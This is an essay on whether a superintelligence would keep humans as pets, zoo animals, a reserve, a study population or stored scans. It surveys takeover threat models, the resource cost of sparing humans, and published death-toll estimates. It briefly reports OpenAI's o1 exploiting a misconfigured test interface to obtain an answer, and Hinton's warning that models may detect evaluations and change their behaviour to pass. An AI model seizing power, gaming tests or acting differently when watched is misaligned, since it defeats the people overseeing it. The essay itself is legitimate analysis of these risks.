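# Whether a superintelligence would keep humans as a study population or a zoo, and whether that would be wrong

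## What it would mean for a superintelligence to keep humans

According to the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of the machines his field hoped to build, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research. Philosophers and journalists still quote the remark when they ask what would happen to humans if machines outclassed them.

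In the article, the remark comes at the end of an argument. Governments and firms would hand more and more economic planning, military strategy and even diplomacy to computers, to save time and money. A computer able to write its own programs could, without any malice, write one that cancelled the ethical rules its makers had given it. A computer able to design a better computer would start a cycle of improvement, and people would no longer be able to check what the machines were doing. By then nobody could safely switch them off. Minsky compared switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defence to cutting off the country's food supply, and he added that the Soviet Union would have the United States at its mercy. Humans would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. Becoming a pet is the good outcome here, since the article's other possibility is that the machine destroys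 humanity.

The quotation may not be accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources, found that Minsky angrily denied another quotation in the same article, a prediction of human-level machines within three to eight years, and wrote a long rebuttal. A scientist who had spent time with Darrach said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. It is unclear whether Minsky also denied the line about pets. He liked to provoke, and Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls a former associate's advice not to use an outrageous statement of Minsky's unless he had repeated it three times. The remark is therefore better evidence of how long people have asked the question than of what Minsky expected.

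Minsky's remark also combines three questions: whether such a machine would keep any humans, how they would live, and whether keeping them would wrong them. His word "lucky" leaves survival to chance, and "pets" describes how the survivors would live, but he doesn't address the moral question there. A machine might keep humans and treat them badly, or treat them well and still wrong them. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even good treatment would wrong them, because a kind owner can still interfere with a pet at will, a condition that political philosophers call domination.

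### Goals and reasons

A *superintelligence* is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field, a definition that follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. A machine that outdid the best people at physics, engineering, strategy and persuasion would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not, however well it plays. The definition does not specify the machine's goals.

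A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from what its makers and other humans want. The standard example is Bostrom's machine that exists to make paper clips and turns everything within reach, including people, into paper clips. In *Life 3.0*, a book on the long-term future of AI, the physicist Tegmark (2017) stresses that this machine would use people for their atoms, not out of hostility. He also argues that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence. His example is computer tournaments in "losing chess", where each side tries to lose and the programs are about as clever as those that try to win.

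A *terminal value* is something an agent wants for its own sake, as the paper-clip machine wants paper clips. An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it serves another goal. The same machine has an instrumental reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't make paper clips while it is off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a general version of this point at a conference in San Francisco, as reported in the *Reason* magazine article *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007). He expected self-improving machines to behave like ultra-rational economic agents, with drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, creativity and acquiring resources. The drive to acquire resources could make them dangerous competitors for humans.

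A machine with only an instrumental reason to keep humans would lose that reason once it found a more efficient way to get the same thing. If it held human survival as a terminal value, it would still have a reason to keep them, but that value alone would guarantee very little about how they lived.

### Five forms of keeping

Here, the *keeper* is the more powerful party that decides how a weaker population lives, and a *kept population* is the people who survive because the keeper allows it, and on its terms. Writers describe this arrangement in several ways, often interchangeably, but these descriptions imply very different numbers of survivors and very different lives.

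A pet lives close to its keeper and depends on it for food and company. *Apple's co-founder* (Snyder, 2015) reports that Elon Musk warned in 2015 that a superintelligence would treat humans like "pet Labradors". The number of survivors would depend on how much human company the keeper wanted, and could range from a few households to everyone. Pets can play, rest and roam as far as their keeper permits, but they do not choose where they live, whether they breed or whether they leave.

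Zoos keep animals for display. Tegmark's example is the panda, which people keep in captivity because it is rare and interesting to look at. A superintelligence that kept humans for display would need only enough of them to sustain a breeding population, so nearly everyone alive at the start could die, or die childless, without defeating that purpose. The survivors could do as they liked inside an enclosure, but they would have no say over its size or who watched them.

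A *reserve* is an area left to a weaker population, whose borders the keeper sets and guards. The journalist Revkin, in *Good News for Earth*, hypothesizes a version of this in which a superintelligence that thrives on energy and information preserves a living planet, with humans among the conserved species, because a living planet generates more information than a dead one. This reason is instrumental and applies more to the biosphere as a whole than to any particular person. There could be as many survivors as the land could feed, from a few thousand to billions. They might farm, marry, worship and govern themselves much as they pleased, but they could not expand beyond the border, and a prudent keeper would presumably also forbid them to build weapons or a rival machine.

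People are a *study population* if the keeper's purpose is to gain information from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, has warned of this possibility (*OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'*, IBTimes UK, 2026). The research would determine how many people survived and how much freedom they had. A keeper studying how human societies develop unaided would have to leave people alone, and might do best never to reveal itself, while one studying how people respond to hunger or isolation would have to impose those conditions on them.

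In the last form, the superintelligence keeps scans of people instead of living bodies. A *scan* is a stored record of a person's brain or body from which a simulation might be run. Some of the researchers Bailey heard in 2007 hoped to build an AI by mapping human brains and reproducing their workings in software, and one project aimed to model 20 billion neurons and 20 trillion connections. They weren't trying to preserve anyone, but a keeper could use such records as an archive. It might hold every scan it had ever made even if no humans were left alive. A stored scan does nothing and experiences nothing. If the keeper ran it, the simulated person could do whatever the simulation allowed, for as long as the keeper let it run. Whether the original person would thereby survive is disputed.

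The number of survivors doesn't show how well they live. If eight billion people were kept only as archived scans, none of them could even take a walk, while a few thousand people in a well-stocked valley might hardly notice that they had a keeper. The forms of keeping can also overlap. A reserve is a convenient place to study people, and a human kept as a pet can also be put on display.

### Tegmark's zookeeper

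The most detailed well-known picture is in *Life 3.0*, where Tegmark describes twelve possible outcomes of advanced AI. In the one he calls "zookeeper", an all-powerful superintelligence keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and occasionally lament their fate. Tegmark supposes that the zoo would take very little of the superintelligence's resources, and that the superintelligence would want at least a minimal breeding population for its entertainment value, the same reason people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. He infers that the humans would probably be less fulfilled than they could be, since zoos today aim more at the happiness of human visitors than at that of pandas.

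Three of his other scenarios, summarized in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), also have a free superintelligence living peacefully with humans. In the "libertarian utopia", property rights protect humans alongside machines. Under the "benevolent dictator", everyone knows the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The "protector god" intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

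Tegmark compares three of these machines using Maslow's pyramid, a psychological scheme that ranks human needs from food and safety at the base to purpose at the top. The protector god attends to meaning and purpose, and the benevolent dictator to education and fun. The zookeeper meets only bodily needs and the need for safety, and it makes the habitat varied enough that the humans are interesting to observe. A benevolent regime might provide the same toy or climbing frame for the humans' sake, but the zookeeper provides it to make them more interesting to watch.

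He also describes a second way humans could end up in a zoo, this time through good intentions. The designers of a friendly AI instruct it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy while it improves itself. It confines them in a vast "happiness factory", where it feeds them, keeps them healthy and entertains them with virtual reality and drugs, and it uses the rest of the Earth and the cosmos for other things. The happiness of these people is a terminal value for this machine, in the sense defined above, whereas the first zookeeper kept humans as a means to entertainment. The second machine is still misaligned if its designers wanted a better life for people than drugged captivity, because its idea of happiness is too crude.

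Tegmark's summary nevertheless lists the zookeeper under "friendly AI", alongside the dictator and the protector god, because in each case the AI coexists with humans because it wants to. This grouping reflects whether humans survive but obscures how they live. Tegmark was not recommending any of the twelve scenarios. He said in IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* that he had misgivings about every one, however positive he tried to make it sound.

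### The cheerful version

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak came to see Minsky's picture as good news. He had earlier feared that robots would "get rid of the slow humans", according to IBTimes UK's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak*. At a technology conference in Austin, Texas, in June 2015, he said he had got over the fear. He said machines would not be able to take charge for hundreds of years, and that when they did, the result would be "really good for humans". ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* quotes him as wanting humans to be "the family pet", looked after all the time. He had begun feeding his own dog filet steak and chicken every night, on the principle of treating others as he would want to be treated.

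Wozniak and Minsky agree that the machines would be in charge, but Minsky thinks their kindness would be luck, while Wozniak gives reasons to expect it. He argues that the machines would be intelligent enough to know that they must preserve nature, including humans. They would also realise that they need humans, and humans would have a special claim on them as the "gods originally".

The argument from nature has two gaps. First, a very intelligent machine would understand ecosystems better than any biologist, but if goals and intelligence are separate, as the losing-chess programs suggest, that understanding would not make it want to preserve them. Humans, by Tegmark's count, have driven eight of eleven elephant species extinct despite their intelligence. Second, a wish to preserve nature would not necessarily protect individual people, since a conservationist can preserve a species or a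 forest while culling many of the animals in it.

These objections don't rule out a milder form of Wozniak's hope. In the opinion article *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, Rafizadeh warns against projecting human rivalry onto machines, because humans evolved their appetite for status and dominance under conditions of scarcity that a machine need not share. The warning is sound, but it applies equally to kindness. Rafizadeh observes that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest, but those people are products of the same evolution.

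Even real affection may not protect a pet. HuffPost UK's *Are We Destined to Be the House Pets of the Robot Revolutionaries?* answers Wozniak with a story about Peg Leg, a sheep the writer's girlfriend was fond of as a child. The sheep had presumably lived quite well until her father killed it and served it for dinner. He told her only years later what she had eaten.

### Why people ask now, and with what evidence

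Prominent researchers now raise the matter as a practical concern. Kokotajlo's warning about zoos appeared in the press on 10 September 2026. On 20 October, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics who did much of the early work behind present AI systems, told a science festival in Tenerife that humans think they are cleverer than chickens and so give them no rights (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026). He thinks it very likely that within a decade machines will do almost any intellectual task much better than people.

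No superintelligence exists, as far as anyone knows, so no one has observed how one would treat people. IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Dead'* (2026), an article about former AI researchers who fear self-improving systems, notes there is no evidence that today's AI can seize control independently. Opinion has shifted on how soon that could change. Sparrow wrote in 2023 that many computer scientists thought the whole discussion silly, but Degroot's column *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (*Science Politics*, 2026) says a machine intelligence equal or superior to any human's "may be imminent".

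The argument therefore has to rely on reasoning, analogy and tests of weaker systems. Reasoning like Omohundro's starts from a general account of goal-directed agents and works out what they would need. Its conclusions hold only for machines that fit that account, and a real superintelligence might not consistently maximise anything.

Analogies are easier to grasp, but the same analogy can support very different predictions. In *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016) asked what games a superintelligence might play with humans. They assumed that its relation to us would be like that of an adult to a child, an expert to a novice or a human to an animal. Adults play peek-a-boo with children, experts tutor novices, and humans watch birds, keep fish tanks and fight bulls. The gap in ability alone cannot tell us which of these relations to expect,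 so the analogy also needs a premise about what the stronger party wants. Hinton's preferred model is a mother whose baby's crying governs what she does, and he stipulates that premise by proposing that engineers build in the maternal concern.

Researchers can place a present-day model in a situation where it holds power over someone weaker and record what it does. But a far more capable successor might behave differently. Hinton also warned that a system that detects an evaluation may change its behaviour in order to pass, which would affect even the present results. He calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on its emissions tests.

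## What it would cost to spare humans, and whether slight care would pay for it

A keeper would spare humans if it valued their survival more than sparing them cost. As a formula, the condition is

*V* > *S* + *D* + *R*

Here *V* is the most the keeper would give up so that humans survive. *S* is the sunlight and matter it would permanently forgo, *D* is what it would lose by slowing its early industrial growth, and *R* is the expected loss from humans who might resist it or build a rival. All four are shares of everything the keeper could eventually own.

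A machine that is indifferent to humans places no value on sparing them (*V* = 0), so it would not keep them if it had to give up anything to do so. *V* could come from an instrumental reason as well as from affection, such as a reward from aliens or from beings who might be running our world as a simulation. The writers who have argued most about this mostly agree that a superintelligence with secure power would give up very little by sparing humans. They disagree about whether *V* would be large enough to outweigh even that small loss.

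### The price of daylight

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* responds to some people who want AI built quickly and argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. He supposes that the machine builds a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors around the Sun that captures all its light, and calculates what it would lose by leaving a hole for daylight to reach Earth.

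From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc with an area of π*r*², where *r* is Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance *d* to Earth, about 150 billion metres, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth's share is the first area divided by the second:

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares it with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77.18 of his $170 billion. Arnault wouldn't notice the loss, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who could use it. Even if he spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could make only about 2.2 billion purchases. Far more things than that cost $77, so he would almost certainly never buy any particular one.

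The comparison rebuts the argument from size, which is all Yudkowsky claims for it, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would refuse to spare humans. Rich people spend much more than $77 on things they care about only a little, and Yudkowsky grants that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one.

He also points out that a machine that did care wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion need 800 gigawatts. Earth receives roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, about 200,000 times as much. If the Sun's output is scaled to Arnault's fortune, the energy for all those bodies comes to less than a twentieth of a cent. Growing food and cleaning air would take far more, but even a thousand times as much energy would come to under 40 cents. A keeper willing to give up only one part in a hundred billion of the Sun's output could therefore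 feed everyone in enclosures, but would not leave the hole in the shell.

Giving up some sunlight to spare humans matters only to a machine that wants all of it. Yudkowsky gives a commercial and a technical reason to expect such a machine. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would consider it a failure and build another. On the technical side, a machine with a hundred desires would want all the sunlight if even one of them could always be satisfied a little better with a little more energy, and a lazy machine might find that building a successor that wasn't lazy took the least effort.

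His example from a real system is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. It scanned the network, found a misconfigured interface that controlled the test machines, and started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. o1 was persisting at a task the evaluators had set, which is weak evidence that an AI would seek energy without limit. The prediction about sunlight therefore depends mainly on the theoretical argument.

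### Delay and danger

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent machine could take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, because plants and animals hold more energy than it takes to extract. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The extra energy could help the machine launch its probes sooner and reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach.

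Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Soares in the comments on the post. He thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a more plausible threat to humans than a Dyson shell. A machine that built factories as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the machine by closer to a month than a year.

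Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the machine's eventual resources. Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters would take less, and keeping people only as scans run on a computer might take only a trillionth.

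In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt describes how the shelters might work. The machine would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build them, pause to move people inside, and then finish expanding, even if that meant boiling the oceans. He thinks the pause would probably last less than a month. Leaving Earth intact and growing in space instead would probably delay the machine by less than a year, and he is more confident that the delay would be less than three years. Much later, giving humans an entire star would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of a patient machine's resources.

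Keeping humans in closer confinement would take fewer resources. A reserve of any size needs a living planet, whereas a zoo needs only the shelters. A machine that cared barely enough to act might therefore stop at the zoo or the archive of scans. Greenblatt doubts that scanning would save much, however, because the machine would have to round people up in either case, and the delay is the main loss.

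A machine that cared only slightly about humans would accept the delay only if it were patient. If waiting a month meant losing more than one part in a million of what it wanted, slight care wouldn't be enough to make it wait. Competition could also increase what a machine loses by waiting. Christiano notes that a few days' lead adds almost nothing to what all the machines together can obtain, but might determine which of them obtains it. He considers a war between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

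The remaining problem is that humans could be dangerous. Soares argues that humans, having just built one superintelligence, could build another that might be a real threat to the first. He thinks it would be easier to take humans apart than to watch them closely enough to stop every attempt. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that the machine could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that running them would take little compared with the energy the person's body uses. Christiano likewise thinks that a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to below a billionth using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

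Both replies assume that the machine has already won. While it was still taking over, it might be only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole, and people could launch missiles, sabotage its equipment or switch on a competitor. It would also have few resources for guards. *R* would be highest when the machine had the fewest resources, so a level of care that would be more than enough to make it build shelters ten years later might save nobody in the first month.

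### Christiano's case for slight kindness

Christiano's main complaint about Soares's post was that it left out the quantities. He estimated that killing humans could increase a machine's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Even a very weak preference about whether humans live or die would outweigh that gain. He thought Soares should have asked whether the machine would have such a preference.

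Christiano thinks people have many preferences strong enough that they would spend a trillionth of their income on them, which for all of humanity is about $100 a year. Most societies would pay much more than that to protect the environment, help aliens, treat fictional characters well, or respect gods that they are fairly sure do not exist. He knows of no plausible account of machine psychology that justifies confidence that an AI wouldn't care about humans at all. He wrote that he could accept a 50 percent chance of complete indifference, but not 90 percent.

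Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that is truly indifferent, and he added a sentence to make this clear. He agreed that the argument for human extinction also needs the premise that the AI will be indifferent. He expects this because he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

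The two men later argued about that step directly. Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about what existing weak agents want, as people care a little about what a cow wants and not only about how cows look. He estimated that humans would devote well over a millionth of their resources to kindness, although evolution was not aimed at making them kind. He also expects an AI to have many loosely related preferences, as humans do, and the more it has, the more likely it is that at least one is kind.

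Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. Early humans had to trade favours, for example, but were not clever enough to track debts and kinship exactly, and they used empathy to predict what others would do. An AI with a different history would lack these features. Christiano replied that a list of ten separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would have their own lists. He was more persuaded by the argument that evolution mostly shaped humans while they were fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become clever, and that training could remove kindness wherever it was a handicap.

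Christiano's example of humans is good evidence against a near-zero probability of kindness, since the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed is somewhat kind to weaker ones. But we can't tell from one species how common kindness is among possible minds, and the example is even weaker evidence about minds that didn't evolve.

### When slight care buys nothing

Even if an AI cared slightly about humans, it might not devote even a slight share of its resources to them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. Unless they want variety, they buy only peaches, rather than filling one percent of the pantry with apples. Similarly, if preserving Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI would lose about a hundred billion stars that it might much rather use for something else.

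Two simple value functions illustrate the tradeoff in sparing humans. Let *W* be the machine's total resources, *c* the share it would lose by sparing them, and *w* the extra value it places on their survival.

- If each additional unit of resources is worth as much as the last, the total value is *W* + *w* when humans survive at no cost. The machine spares them only if *w* is greater than *cW*. The richer it expects to be, the more it has to care.
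- If each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, the total is log *W* + *w*. The machine spares humans if *w* is greater than −log(1 − *c*), which is almost exactly *c* when *c* is small. With *c* at one billionth, a *w* of two billionths is enough, however rich the machine becomes.

Christiano's argument works easily for the doubling machine and often fails for the other. A reader of Redwood Research's notes gives an example in which each extra star is worth as much as the last. The AI loses one unit of value for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses for its own purposes. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion somewhat to keep them alive. It values what humans would do with a star at only 10 units, so it would never give them one to use as they liked, only what they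 needed to stay alive and perhaps be happy. But if the delay meant losing a whole galaxy, as the other commenter supposes, the same AI would let them die, because a hundred billion stars are worth far more to it than eight billion lives.

Greenblatt replied that by slight care he meant a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, even after learning how much that share could achieve. He thinks such care is fairly natural, and argues that even strongly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The example shows that people can care about those who already exist, and not only about how much good the universe ends up containing. His critic agreed that humans often behave this way but thought it a poor description of agents produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

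The machine might also care slightly about many things besides humans. If it cares about a billion causes as much as it cares about people, it may use up the resources it is willing to give before it reaches any particular one. If it values whales and chimpanzees as highly as humans, it will have to protect whole ecosystems, which takes more resources than keeping people in shelters. It may also find a substitute for humans that needs less. One commenter compares this to satisfying the wish for a pet with a plush toy. A keeper that wanted human company might be content with something that only resembled a person.

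An AI could have preferences about humans without wanting to leave them as they are. Soares expects that if an AI cared about "something kinda like humans", existing people probably wouldn't be the best version of it, and the AI would build an improved copy. Critics of Greenblatt suggest other preferences that an AI might pick up in training, such as making Earth as law-abiding as possible or filling it with rewarding work for a personal assistant. Any of these preferences could lead an AI to kill the people alive now or change them beyond recognition.

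Soares doubts that humans themselves are kind in the relevant sense. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but if he could spend it on satisfying them in a way that also led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship, he would do that instead. Christiano thought most people would notice if the creatures hated the proposed help, and would try something else. Respecting another being's wishes usually includes respecting its autonomy, and an AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human good to see that people don't want it to kill them. The exchange changed Soares's view a little. He came to think there was at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would keep today's humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred.

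### Estimates of how many would die

Several of these writers have given numbers. All of them are personal judgements, and they assume different things.

| Who | Assuming | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | An AI takeover | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths |
| Greenblatt, in comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* | A takeover by misaligned AI | A 50% chance that over 99% of people die; later 20%, with a 40% chance that over half die |
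| Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's notes (2025) | A takeover by misaligned AI | About 50% of people die on average; a 25% chance of extinction |
| Levin (2026) | No takeover assumed | 29% extinction or a tiny remnant; 8% that between 1% and 99% die; 63% that under 1% die |
| Levin (2026) | An AI takeover | About 89% of people die on average |

Greenblatt counts a takeover only if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, not if they acquire it through deals with humans that they largely honour. His definition of death includes scanning people against their will, unless they would accept it on reflection, and rewiring someone so thoroughly that they become a very different person. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die in this sense within 300 years.

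He builds his estimate from three causes of death, the largest of which is industrial growth. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from their own preferences or from trade with others. He also thinks it about 20 percent likely that a small motive would fail because of impatience, competition or error. Multiplying 85 percent by 80 percent gives roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He raises this slightly because the AIs might have a strong motive or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

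He adds an 8 percent chance that the AIs cause many deaths because they want to kill people or change them in ways that amount to death. Half of those cases end in extinction. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Together these risks bring the chance of extinction to about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points to the average death toll.

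He later became more pessimistic. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity from about 25 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of something like extinction to 25 percent. He seems to have meant extinction from industrial growth alone, which he had put at 15 percent. If his other figures stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be about a third. The change came partly from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. His view of how likely an AI is to care about humans for its own reasons is also unsettled. In one comment he puts it above 50 percent, and in another he puts the chance that an AI cares enough to spend one part in ten billion at about 35 percent.

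Levin, responding to Greenblatt, thinks the death toll would probably be either very small or nearly total. To kill billions and spare the rest, a machine would need an unlikely combination of motives: caring enough to take power without killing everyone, but not enough to mind billions of deaths as a side effect. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, and either they would win early or the machine would exterminate them to end the threat. Levin adds that societies withstand pandemics and armies until their hospitals, power grids and defences fail, after which deaths rise very quickly.

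Levin also compares the problem to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. He calls the analogy loose, and the pattern depends on the physics of impact, which has no obvious counterpart in a machine's motives. His argument from resistance is stronger, but it applies mainly to the period before the machine is secure. Greenblatt's shelters would come later, when resistance would be hopeless.

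Levin's 89 percent looks very different from the rest of his forecast because it leaves out the 63 percent of cases in which few people die. If the takeover cases are the other 37 percent, and the 8 percent in the middle group kill half of humanity on average, the expected death toll is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89 percent of humanity. His remaining 29 percent combines extinction with survival by a tiny fraction of humans in "zoo-like conditions of total disempowerment", and he gives no separate probability for the zoo.

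### Where care could come from

An AI's slight care for humans might come from the human writing on which developers train language models. Christiano points out that these systems learn to imitate people, who are often kind, and that developers reward them for being kind to users. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects that an AI with values loosely drawn from human culture would learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave them alone because they already existed, perhaps in a small corner of the universe with no chance to grow.

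The main objection is that human writing contains cruelty as well as kindness, and a system that can imitate anyone can imitate Stalin as readily as Buddha. Later training may also weaken whatever the system learned from people, particularly if developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Tests on current models, such as how they weigh humans against animals, can't show whether their values would survive that training.

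Kindness also brought humans social benefits that it might not bring a superintelligence. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares observes that people are good at detecting those who want to make deals but don't really care about their partners, so such people do less well. But people might be unable to detect false concern in a superintelligence, and once it held power it would have little need for their trust.

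Developers could instead try to build in care. Soares agrees that this would work if they succeeded, because an AI that enjoyed having humans around more than anything it could make from their atoms would not kill them. If care turned out to be fairly easy to instil, he writes in *Niceness is unnatural*, an AI might not share human tastes in art or humour, but it might still cooperate with people and not oppose them when they used a sizable part of the stars for their own purposes. But he objects that nobody yet knows how to instil it. And if an AI has taken over against its makers' wishes, their attempt to shape its values has already failed at least in part. Greenblatt thinks the part that worked could still include some care for people. The reader who proposed the example with the stars disagrees, and puts the chance that training leaves an AI with preferences like those at about 1 percent.

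In 2025 Hinton proposed a more specific version of this approach, in which engineers would build a maternal instinct into AI. If the instinct took hold, *V* would be large. A mother doesn't weigh feeding her child against other uses for the milk, and a machine that felt this way about people would protect them even during a dangerous takeover, when slight care would be too weak.

The proposal describes the motive that engineers should aim for but doesn't tell them how to produce it. Human mothers have the instinct because of a long evolutionary history that machines don't share, and Yudkowsky says superintelligences won't come to love people as parents love their children unless someone works out how to make them do so. The analogy also leaves open what the machine would want for the people in its care. Soares asks what an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would do about the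 baby growing up. Babies don't ask to become adults, though most parents want them to. An AI with a strong protective instinct but no wish for humans to mature might keep them safe and dependent for as long as it could.

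## Humans as objects of study

A keeper could have a reason to spare humans even if it didn't care about them. If it expected to learn something from them that it couldn't learn elsewhere with fewer resources, the value of that information would add to *V*, the most it would give up for their survival. It might value the information for its own sake, as a curious person does, or only as a means to other goals. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose neural networks contributed to modern speech recognition and translation, developed a theory of curiosity and concluded from it that AIs would be protective of humans. Elon Musk has based the safety strategy at his AI company, xAI, on a similar claim.

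### Curiosity as a search for simpler descriptions

In Schmidhuber's theory, curiosity is a drive to find shorter descriptions of what one has observed. An observer can store anything it sees or hears as a string of bits. If it discovers a pattern in the string, it can store the pattern instead and save space, which computer scientists call compression. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, separates the beauty of data from its interest. Data looks beautiful to an observer that can describe it briefly, and it is interesting for as long as the observer is getting better at describing it. If *C*(*t*) is the number of bits the observer needs at time *t*, its reward for the next step of learning is

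*C*(*t*) − *C*(*t* + 1)

Suppose a century of tide readings from a harbour takes up a million bits. An observer that knows nothing about tides has to store nearly all of them. When it works out that tides follow the Moon and the Sun, it can store the readings as a rule plus some corrections, in perhaps 10,000 bits, and its reward is the 990,000 bits saved. It gets no reward for going through the same readings again. It never gets any from television static, which has no pattern, and it gets almost none from a blank screen, whose pattern is obvious from the start. An observer with this drive therefore looks for things it doesn't yet understand but could soon learn to.

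The 2007 paper proposes giving machines the drive by rewarding a learning program for actions that improve compression. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) argues that the same drive motivates infants, mathematicians, dancers and comedians.

*Taking the AI's Perspective*, an essay in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises Schmidhuber's argument that a machine that looked for simple explanations would be safe for humans. Simpler explanations are more often correct, and people often find simple things beautiful, such as a symmetrical face, where one half predicts the other. On his account, the machine would therefore have some taste for both science and art, and would see humans as interesting and useful allies because they produce both.

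The theory limits how long this interest could last. The 2008 paper calls data "temporarily interesting" because the reward stops when the observer has nothing more to learn, and a superintelligence would presumably learn about humans quickly. In a later interview with the consulting firm BCG, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber predicted that superintelligent AIs would have little interest in humans and would be mostly interested in one another, as frogs are in other frogs. He still saw no reason for fear, since people don't kill ants just for being less intelligent, and he said all the world's ants weigh about as much as all its people.

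A different argument is that humans would survive because the machines would ignore them. Ants survive this way because people have left them plenty of room, and even so, builders destroy ant nests without thinking about it. A machine whose goals required all the sunlight wouldn't leave humans that room.

Schmidhuber also doubts that anyone could ensure that protective machines would end up in charge. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that once someone publishes a recipe for self-improving AI, users will give their systems many different goals, and competition for physical resources will determine which goals prevail. A curious machine could protect humans only if it did well in that competition.

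### xAI's plan

Musk presented his version in July 2023, when he launched xAI. Fortune (2023) reports that he planned to train its models to be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking. He said an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because a universe with humanity is much more interesting than one without. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Musk's reasons for preferring curiosity to a moral code. Programmers who wrote a moral code would have to decide whose morality to use, and Musk feared that an AI trained to be good might become the opposite.

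Musk defended the plan at length in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He began from xAI's mission, which is to understand the universe. Understanding the universe requires existing and being curious, he argued, so an AI with this mission would want intelligence to last and spread. It would also want to know where humanity will go, and it could find that out only if humanity continued. Musk said he loves Mars, but that it is mostly rocks and Earth is much more interesting.

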